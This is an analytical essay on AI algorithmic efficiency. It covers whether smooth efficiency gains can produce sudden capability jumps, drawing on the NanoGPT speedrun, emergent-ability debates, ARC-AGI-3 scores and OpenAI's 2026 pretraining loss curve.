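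METR (2026) used an AI model to help classify the records by originality. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting a schedule, produced a factor of about 21 out of the 31, or 89% on a log scale. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues credit 88% of the gains in their analysis to two big advances. The contest did produce one widely adopted invention, an optimiser called Muon. It cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes when it was introduced, and developers later used it in frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2.

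Speedrun contestants time each record with all the earlier improvements in place, which avoids the overlap that distorts one-at-a-time tests. Progress has also been surprisingly steady. METR (2026) used interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates to calculate that each 1% gain took very roughly 16 hours of work, and found little sign that this figure was rising. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*.

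But the rules almost guarantee that progress comes in small steps. The training text is fixed, which excludes the gains that Patel and Han measured, and the model must stay small. By early 2025, a record run used only about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so a method that helps only at 10^22 FLOP would probably not set a record.

Some winning tricks may also be useless outside the contest. Jordan, who founded it, agrees that certain methods are unlikely to scale. Others keep at least part of their advantage in larger models. In October 2024, when the speedrun code was about 3.5 times faster than the original, Jordan scaled it up to 1.5 billion parameters. It matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. Gundlach found similar speed-ups in the contest's small and medium tracks, and no method whose advantage clearly grew with size.

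### Byrnes's breakdown

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "algorithm" for different things, which Byrnes separates. Byrnes counts the switch to the Transformer as a large gain, but thinks all later improvements to the core learning method (network design, optimisers and so on) have probably made it less than 10 times more efficient since 2018. Byrnes treats techniques that let models handle long documents as a separate category, important but hard to quantify, and better data, including distillation from stronger models, as another. Training from human feedback, long reasoning and tool use also matter, but Byrnes doesn't think efficiency is a useful measure for them.

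That leaves engineering to suit particular hardware, which takes enormous effort and can only help so much, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. One commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 and found that they used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed, with little improvement over that period. Engineers were mostly keeping efficiency from falling as clusters grew. If an analyst treats that work as an algorithmic gain and also treats the larger cluster as more compute, they count the same progress twice.

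Byrnes tests the account on the falling cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it in 2019. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model that did slightly better on a broad set of benchmarks for about $73, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 in this roughly 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to hardware-specific engineering and 8 to better data.

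Only the total is a measurement. Byrnes chose the parts to show that a modest explanation could account for it, and he says he has no experience training language models. Still, Patel and Han's experiment seven months later gave 3.7 for models and 12 for data, so his figures were fairly close for guesses.

Some readers would also count reinforcement learning as a saving in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Counting it would add another large advance to the list, although reasoning models also cost more to run.

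### How a large invention can look smooth

A scale-dependent method provides part of its benefit when it is introduced and the rest over the following years, as developers train larger models. According to figures from Gundlach and colleagues, the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017 to 352 at the scale of 2023, or about 29% a year. Gradual gains from a single breakthrough can therefore look like the result of many new ideas.

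The initial factor of 77 is harder to dismiss. For an LSTM with the fitted exponent, 77 times more compute would cut the reducible loss by about a quarter. A laboratory that switched designs at that scale, with everything else equal, should have seen a real jump in performance. The best-known estimate of the trend, by Ho and colleagues, couldn't have shown such a jump because they assumed in their main formula that efficiency grows at a constant rate. Their smooth curve is therefore not evidence that progress was smooth.

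The size of the step also depends on when somebody makes the discovery. If developers had followed the 2020 rule up to 10^24 FLOP, the Chinchilla correction would have cut the compute they needed by a factor of about 18 at once. The same equation gives a factor of only 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP. Forethought illustrates the general point by imagining a world that doesn't discover the Transformer until 2026, where even a bad first version might be a hundred times more efficient than the LSTM.

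Such discoveries may be hard to make early, because at small scales a scale-dependent method can look ordinary, or even worse than a well-tuned rival. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that matter most at scale need the most compute to find and confirm. This favours smooth progress in one respect, because developers tend to notice a method around the scale where it starts to help, while its advantage is still modest.

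Gundlach and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own results, describing progress as long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. They suggest that future gains may depend on finding fundamentally new designs. Byrnes agrees that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do. He expects a new kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and thinks a very sudden rise in capability could follow.

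The evidence for this reading consists of two advances in eleven years, one of which was the correction of a mistake. That is too little to estimate how often such advances occur or how large the next will be. Recent progress doesn't fit the pattern especially well either. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so the Transformer's advantage, which grows with training compute, can't fully explain the improvement. Epoch AI considers better data the more likely cause. If so, the latest gains probably resemble the speedrun more than the arrival of the Transformer, unless one of the companies' secret methods was a large advance.

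## Can a smooth gain in efficiency appear as a sudden new ability?

A smooth gain in efficiency can appear as a sudden new ability, at least on tasks where an answer is correct only if every part is right. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a single false step invalidates a proof. On tasks like these, a model can improve steadily for a long time but keep failing, then start succeeding within a few months. A sudden new ability is therefore weak evidence of a sudden gain in efficiency.

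### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake spoils the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p^50. Raising p from 90% to 99% raises that probability from about 0.5% to about 60%.

In the table, each row halves the error rate of the row above.

| Errors per step | Success on 5 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
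|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.5% | under 0.001% |
| 5% | 77% | 8% | under 0.001% |
| 2.5% | 88% | 28% | under 0.001% |
| 1.25% | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 0.63% | 97% | 73% | 4% |
| 0.31% | 98% | 86% | 21% |

Progress appears to slow down on five-step tasks but speed up sharply on 50-step tasks. On 500-step tasks, there is almost no progress until the last two rows.

The loss on a single step is −ln(p), so the chance of completing n steps is e^(−n × loss). A small, smooth fall in loss therefore has a large effect when n is large. But the average pretraining loss falls far too slowly to produce the rise from 0.5% to 60%, which requires the loss on each step to fall roughly tenfold, from 0.105 to 0.010. With the exponent of 0.05 used in the earlier illustration, a tenfold fall would take a compute multiplier of about 10^20. If real models do improve this much on long tasks, their loss on the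 decisive steps must be falling much faster than their average loss on ordinary text. This is plausible, since most words in ordinary text have nothing to do with any particular task. For the same reason, nobody can infer a model's reliability on long tasks directly from its pretraining loss.

In practice, a model can also recover from some mistakes. If it gets 10% of steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of those mistakes, it effectively gets 99% of steps right. Learning to check its work could therefore raise its success rate on the whole task from 0.5% to 60%, even if its first attempts at each step didn't improve. But mistakes often cluster in the hardest tasks, which makes the overall rise more gradual than in the table.

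### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) started the argument about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Their examples included multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks. Performance stayed close to chance until models reached a certain scale and then rose well above chance, so extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the ability.

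Wei and colleagues also noted that developers probably weren't yet training models in the best way. The model size at which an ability appears is therefore not fixed, because a better method can produce the same ability in a smaller model or with less training compute.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that scores such as exact match (full marks for a perfect answer and none for anything else) rose sharply, while the probability of each correct token changed smoothly and predictably. For example, a model that has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right 50% of the time has an exact-match score of 3%. At 80% per digit the score is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. A metric that counted correct digits would show steady progress.

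*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. Let a model's hidden score be

z = a·log(s) + b

where s is its scale and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in scale adds the same amount to z. If a test passes a model only when z exceeds some threshold, the result flips from fail to pass at one particular scale, although z never jumps. Averaging easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent threshold. The book's remedy is to check whether a jump survives a change of metric, of prompt and of the group of questions, and whether it has an identifiable mechanism inside the network.

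Smooth metrics do make abilities easier to predict, as Schaeffer and colleagues' argument implies, but the forecast has to be very accurate. If a researcher expects the next model to be 98% reliable per step and it turns out to be 99% reliable, its success rate on a 50-step task will be 60% instead of the predicted 36%. Early successes are also easy to miss, because a model with a 0.5% chance of completing each task will probably fail all 100 tasks in a test. And researchers can't use smooth metrics to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

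A sudden jump in ability can matter even when a different metric shows smooth progress. Someone who wants a working program gets no benefit when per-step reliability rises from 90% to 95%, but benefits greatly when it reaches 99%. The jump is an artefact in the sense that nothing changed suddenly inside the model, but it can still determine when a company starts using AI for a job or when a criminal becomes able to use it.

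### Thresholds in the loss

Du and colleagues disagreed that metrics were the whole explanation. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), they compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They tested models saved at intermediate points of training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. They measured accuracy and two continuous metrics, the probability a model gave to the correct answer and the Brier score. On all three, abilities emerged once the loss fell below a certain threshold.

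The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that is always certain of a randomly chosen option averages 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. So the score can halve just because a model has become less overconfident, even if its answers are no more accurate. This probably explains why Du and colleagues saw the Brier score fall even before the threshold, while it remained no better than random guessing.

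*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a proposal to call an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition ties emergence closely to efficiency, because better methods lower the loss. In the earlier illustration, with an irreducible loss of 1.5, suppose an ability begins to appear at a loss of 2.30. A model at 2.32 needs a compute multiplier of only about 1.6 to get there. The same multiplier would take another model from 2.40 to 2.38, with no visible effect. Depending on a model's starting loss, a modest gain can therefore bring a new ability when a much larger one would not.

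The evidence for thresholds in general is weaker. MMLU and C-Eval are both multiple-choice tests, so the threshold could mark the point where models learn to match an answer to its letter, rather than where they learn the subjects. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the link between loss and ability can disappear on data unlike the training data. Reinforcement learning also weakens the link. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, so a threshold in that loss can't explain why o3 could do things that GPT-4o couldn't.

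### The luck of the training run

Chance can also produce a jump. Zhao and colleagues, in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), trained many small models on addition and tested whether they could add numbers longer than those in training. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds, which set the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, some models generalised well and others poorly, with few in between. Depending on which seeds the researchers picked, performance could appear to improve smoothly with model size or jump suddenly.

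On this account, the chance of ending up in the good cluster changes gradually with size. Suppose the chance is 30% at one size and 70% at the next, and a laboratory trains one model of each size. The laboratory has a 49% chance of seeing the ability appear between the two sizes, a 42% chance of seeing no change, and a 9% chance of seeing the ability disappear.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studies five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Training was smooth overall, but individual abilities appeared abruptly, when a model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for that task. So at least some jumps have a real cause inside the network and would still appear under a different metric.

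A developer can predict such an ability only as a probability, and needs many training runs to estimate it. Developers can afford this for small models, but nobody trains a frontier model ten times to see how often a skill appears. Frontier models are also at least a thousand times larger than most of the models in these experiments, and may learn such simple patterns almost every time. No one knows whether chance still affects which of the hardest skills they learn.

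### From under 1% to 70% on ARC-AGI-3

A sudden rise can have many causes, as a recent test shows. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, describes 135 small puzzle games, of which the foundation keeps 110 private. A player sees a grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so must work out the rules and the goal. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two of ten members of the public finished it.

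The scoring is steep by design. For each completed level, the score is roughly

(human moves / AI moves)²

so an AI that needs ten times as many moves as the human baseline gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a player can reach them only by completing the earlier ones. In a game with five levels, a system that completes the first two with twice the human number of moves scores 5%. A system that completes all five with 10% more moves than the human baseline scores 83%.

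A model that scores near zero could therefore still partly understand a task. ARC Prize examined 160 replays, with the help of AI coding tools, for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned within six moves that one action rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to copy the target picture, and it scored zero. In another game, it finished the first level with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, then failed the second level because of that mistake.

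The table shows how quickly scores rose on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The standard setup lets a model keep only the notes it writes for itself between moves. A provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.2% | – |
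| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | – |

The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder.

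### How much of the rise was efficiency?

The test setup has a large effect on scores. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official setup at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out each game again. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. This is a kind of efficiency gain, but it needed no new training.

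Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got 95.35% from the same model by having it write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what it saw, and use the program to plan its moves. That figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because they replayed any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The public games are also easier than the private ones. Still, in July the model already had most of what it needed to beat the public games.

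Such software doesn't always carry over to new games. The foundation found that a hand-built system raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

A change of setup can't explain the rise in the standard column, though. The models themselves got much better at working with only their own notes. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track events. That resembles the method Zeng and colleagues had to impose on its predecessor, so part of what looks like a new ability may be an old outside technique that the model learned in training. ARC Prize had predicted this in its launch paper, noting that step-by-step reasoning also began as an outside technique.

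The compute used during the test also affects the score. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because the model needed fewer moves when it reasoned more about each one.

Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of test. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier benchmarks, because Gemini 3 used their number code for colours without being told it. The foundation deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games unlike the public ones, so practising on imitations of the public games should help less. General training on long tasks could still help a great deal, and an analyst could not separate its effect from that of better algorithms.

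That leaves training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Without the companies' compute figures, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the remaining rise, or calculate a compute multiplier from these scores.

The clearest evidence of efficiency comes from small systems. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built from an open model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder pruned the model, reduced most of the remaining parameters to 3 bits each and used distillation to repair the damage. The original model would need 352 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, but about 66 at 3 bits, even before pruning. The system ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. Nine months earlier, no frontier model had reached 1% on the ARC Prize Foundation's own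 test.

However, Frieder built the system for this contest, so it isn't fair to compare it with a general model that has never seen the format. He attributes its success to many complementary design and training choices, none decisive on its own. The system also came three months after GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed the benchmark. Like DeepSeek's distilled students, it made an existing ability much cheaper. So did a 76-million-parameter model that, Faisal reports, scored 35.69% on the older ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24% with a model about 50 times larger, though on a different set of puzzles.

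### Sudden on which scale?

Even if people knew all the causes of a rise in capability, they could disagree about whether it was sudden. Measured capability rises in steps because there is nothing to measure between model releases. An analyst who calls one step a jump has to show that it was larger than the earlier ones, and its size depends on the scale used to measure capability.

For example, OpenAI's score on the standard setup rose by 7 percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, then by 55 from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. But each step multiplied the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by about 20, so the two gains are about equal on that scale. Capabilities indices would also treat them as equal because they use logistic curves. However, nothing about the games makes odds the right scale.

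The apparent size of a gain depends on how it is counted, even in hours, which might seem a more natural unit. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes with a 50% success rate. This was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. In minutes, that one upgrade added more than all earlier progress in AI. In doublings it added 1.3, which is a large step but hardly a historic one. Minutes have a true zero, but they measure the length of tasks rather than ability. A child who takes an hour over a sum that an adult does in a minute isn't obviously 60 times worse at arithmetic, because the time people need for a problem tends to grow very steeply with its difficulty.

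A method that reaches a given result with a tenth of the compute is ten times as efficient, whatever scale is used to measure ability. The choice of scale matters when someone converts that gain into an amount of intelligence. A claim that algorithms suddenly improved can therefore be tested in units of compute, as long as the size of the run is stated, but a claim that AI suddenly became "twice as capable" can't be tested in this way.

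Some facts about ability, such as the date a model first passed a particular mark, are the same on any scale that ranks the models in the same order. In March 2026 the best frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and by early September GPT-6 Astra was using fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. That change was sudden for anyone whose plans depended on AI being unable to do this, even if every underlying measure had improved at a constant rate.

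## Has efficiency already produced a jump at the frontier?

Progress at the frontier has sped up at least twice in recent years. In 2024, as developers trained models to reason at length before answering, the best scores on capabilities indices began to rise about twice as fast. In early 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss, which had barely moved for almost three years, began to fall steeply. Better methods and extra compute contributed to both changes, but the companies haven't published enough to show how much each contributed.

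### The 2024 acceleration

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of its data as in the two years before. It dates this 90% acceleration to April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

Part of the contrast comes from how early GPT-4 was. GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, and GPT-4 scored 125.8 a year later. By April 2024 the record had risen only to 127.3, but it then climbed to 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and the next-longest lead, according to Epoch AI, lasted little more than three months. The index rose 17 points a year between the end of GPT-4's lead and GPT-5, but only 10 points a year between GPT-4's release and GPT-5, compared with 7 in the year before GPT-4. Measured from GPT-4's release, progress still sped up, but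 by about 40% instead of doubling.

Epoch AI ran a stricter test in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, using the ECI, METR's time horizons, and two indexes built from mathematics tests and WeirdML's machine-learning tasks, respectively. The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. They fitted each curve to the scores of earlier AI models only, used it to predict the scores of later ones, then added another model and repeated. They chose the curve with the smallest average error over the following six months, which guards against flexible curves that fit the past closely but forecast badly.

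On every measure except WeirdML, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so it is fairly clear that progress sped up, but the new rate is unclear.

A single straight line gave the best forecasts of WeirdML scores. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike most tasks that companies use for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Progress may have sped up less in work that is harder to grade.

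### What reasoning models added

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the 2024 acceleration, although the dates don't match perfectly. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the bend in the ECI. Two non-reasoning models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had passed GPT-4 by June. The fitting method may explain some of the gap, because two trend lines that have to meet can match a sudden jump only if the steeper one starts before it.

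The blogger nostalgebraist looks at each company separately in a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong. The 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, whose models then set most of the records. Anthropic's models show no such acceleration in 2024, but their progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Each company therefore doubled its own speed once, rather than the frontier doubling its speed twice, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later. Other people attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. If nostalgebraist is right, the same method produced both accelerations, and neither company can expect to get that gain again.

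Comparing two OpenAI models gives a rough estimate of the gain. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but they score 128 and 147 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Ho and colleagues estimated that ten times more training compute adds about 11 points to the index on average. The 19-point difference is therefore equivalent to about 45 times more training compute, or between 25 and 200 times using their highest and lowest slopes. OpenAI released the models only eleven months apart, while most estimates of algorithmic progress are between 2 and 10 times a year.

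But 45 is not a compute multiplier. OpenAI used extra compute for reinforcement learning on o3, and o3 works much longer on each question. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the whole period, in which companies increased the compute they used for both reinforcement learning and answering questions within a few months. Reinforcement learning made the extra compute useful, but nobody can tell from the scores how much of the gain would have remained without that compute.

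### OpenAI's loss series

Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem because it leaves out reinforcement learning and written reasoning. In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the latest models are below 0.8, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). A model gives the correct token a typical probability of 37% at a loss of 0.99, 40% at 0.91 and 47% at 0.76.

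Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR fitted two connected lines to the series of 13 models, leaving out one unreleased internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

The old rate is an average over a very uneven period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. Most of the earlier fall came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By Epoch AI's dates for those two models, the loss fell by 0.08 in a year. The 2026 rate is about twice that, but far faster than the rate in the years just before it.

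GPT-4.5, a much larger model released in February 2025, apparently had a loss close to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. A plot of OpenAI's lowest loss to date would therefore show some of the fall in loss a year before the bend.

### What could have bent the curve

At least five causes are possible, and they could have worked together. Each predicts something that OpenAI could check with its own data.

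| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| More training compute | On a plot of loss against compute instead of date, the bend shrinks or disappears |
| Better training data | Loss falls most on text similar to the new data |
| Better algorithms | With the same data and compute, the new recipe beats the old one on most kinds of text |
| AI help with research | The fast pace continues, or increases, as the AI tools improve |
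| A quirk of the test set | Other private test text shows no such bend |

The effect of data is especially hard to rule out, because the test set consists of OpenAI's own computer code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training text as one of the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains. A company that doubled that share could lower its model's loss on this test without predicting other text any better. A large role for data is plausible, because data contributed more than recipes in Patel and Han's small-scale experiments.

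AI may also have helped. Huxiu reports that some OpenAI researchers say key ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra's pretraining came from discussions with Codex, the company's coding tool. These accounts don't show how much later researchers would have had the same ideas without Codex.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. OpenAI hasn't published that, but the start-up Magic has for its own models. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) gives losses on private code at four levels of compute, each about ten times the one before. The loss fell by 10% with the first increase, 9% with the second and 4% with the third. OpenAI's loss fell by 16%, from 0.91 to 0.76. On Magic's curve, a fall that large takes about 70 times more compute starting from the smallest model, and well over 100 times more starting from the second smallest.

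So OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining may have grown around a hundredfold. This estimate is rough, because the two companies used different code and trained at different scales. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from extra compute and how much from better methods. Better methods could in principle account for much of the gain, since Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the training compute.

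### Could the bend be an artefact?

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but takes the possibility seriously, partly because OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

One possible cause is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI adopted one with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary usually means fewer, longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Suppose the old tokeniser splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new tokeniser splits the same file into 900 tokens and the model predicts the file equally well, the total is still 910, but the average rises to 1.01.

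If OpenAI didn't correct for the 2024 tokeniser change, its graph understates the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the plateau looks too flat and the factor of seven is too high. That change can't explain why the loss started falling quickly two years later, though another tokeniser change could. Magic avoids the problem by reporting loss per byte of text instead of per token.

The choice of test text has advantages as well as drawbacks. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call the company's internal code their best held-out test because they know it isn't on the public internet, so a model can't have memorised it from there. They even joke that a model is its loss on that code. The test text also stays the same for all the models.

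A fixed test can still favour newer models. If the files are recent, the programming tools they use will appear in the training text of newer models but not in GPT-4's. Programmers also increasingly write code with AI, and a new model trained on plenty of AI-written code may predict such files better. The small size of the test set is less of a worry, because every model is tested on the same files and luck is unlikely to make one model after another look better. Results on a second private collection, such as unpublished research papers, would settle most of these doubts.

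### Two years of gains at once

Progress may have continued during the flat years, because the loss stays the same when a developer uses efficiency gains to make models smaller and cheaper. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, models from mid-2024 such as GPT-4o were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4 but performed as well or better. Patel and Han add that companies train frontier models on up to 100 times more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends for their size. This wastes training compute but makes the models cheaper to run for customers and during reinforcement learning.

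OpenAI did try a much larger model, GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. Its scores were at least as good as the scaling trend predicted, but many people were disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. For a while, reinforcement learning looked like a better use of money.

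gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks this history largely explains the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements that researchers had found in the meantime, and used computing capacity that had been growing all along. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra left enough time for another large training run. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but considers it the explanation to beat and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

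To see how large the effect could be, suppose a laboratory's methods become three times as efficient every year. For two years it uses the entire gain to reduce its training compute, and then it returns to its original compute. The table uses the exponent of 0.05 from the earlier illustration.

| Year | Training compute | Efficiency | Effective compute | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
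| 2024 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 2025 | 1/9 | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| 2026 | 1 | 27 | 27 | 85 |

The loss is flat for two years and then drops by 15%, although efficiency grew at the same rate throughout. Efficiency gains produced the whole improvement since 2023. They accumulated gradually, but the laboratory's spending decisions made the improvement visible all at once. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the laboratory had made a breakthrough in 2026.

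This account fits what is publicly known about OpenAI and requires no sudden discovery, but it doesn't rule one out, because secret methods could have contributed to Spud or its successors. If it is right, the loss will fall more slowly once the stored-up improvements and spare computing capacity run out.

### A loss of 0.76 and new mathematics

According to Pachocki, the falling loss abruptly changed what OpenAI's models could do. Huxiu reports that models with a loss below 0.8 had transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. When the loss reached about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in the company's internal chat.

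*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the results that OpenAI released in October 2026. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems, and the company published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete machine-checked proofs accompanied 42% of the published results. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation on average, so the results didn't depend on thousands of AI agents working together on each problem.

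For mathematicians, this was a very sudden change. But the model solved only 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%. A smooth improvement in its reliability on the individual steps of a proof could produce such a rise, so the burst of results is not evidence that efficiency jumped just before it.

It is also unclear whether the loss itself was decisive. OpenAI was improving its reinforcement learning at the same time, and the pattern comes from one company crossing the 0.76 mark once. Lower loss may still help directly. Huxiu describes an OpenAI study from November 2026 in which models with lower pretraining loss could do more complex reasoning without writing it out.

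Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At the recent rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to that range in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate. Researchers can extend the line on the graph to project future losses, but they can tell which abilities come with a given loss only after a model reaches it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

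Pachocki also thinks that AI research itself could see a burst like the one in mathematics. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports his view that there "could conceivably" be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. That would be a true jump in efficiency, but so far the idea rests on an analogy with mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, while a new training method has to be tested in experiments that take time and compute.

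### Where loss and capability disagree

Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. The two companies' numbers aren't comparable, because they depend on each company's tokeniser and test text. More importantly, Kaplan argued that a model's loss can be a poor guide to its capability after reinforcement learning.

The table uses the loss comparisons reported by Kaplan and others and shows Anthropic's internal index beside Epoch AI's public one. It also includes GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the start and end of OpenAI's plateau.

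| Earlier and later model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | About equal | 127 and 149 | 128 and 147 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost equal | 130 and 140 | 130 and 142 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 | 137 and 147 |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | Similar | – | 126 and 152 |

Epoch AI's scores are very close to Anthropic's figures for OpenAI's models, which readers might otherwise doubt because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. The most striking result is in the last row, where OpenAI's models gained 26 points on the public index while their pretraining loss hardly changed.

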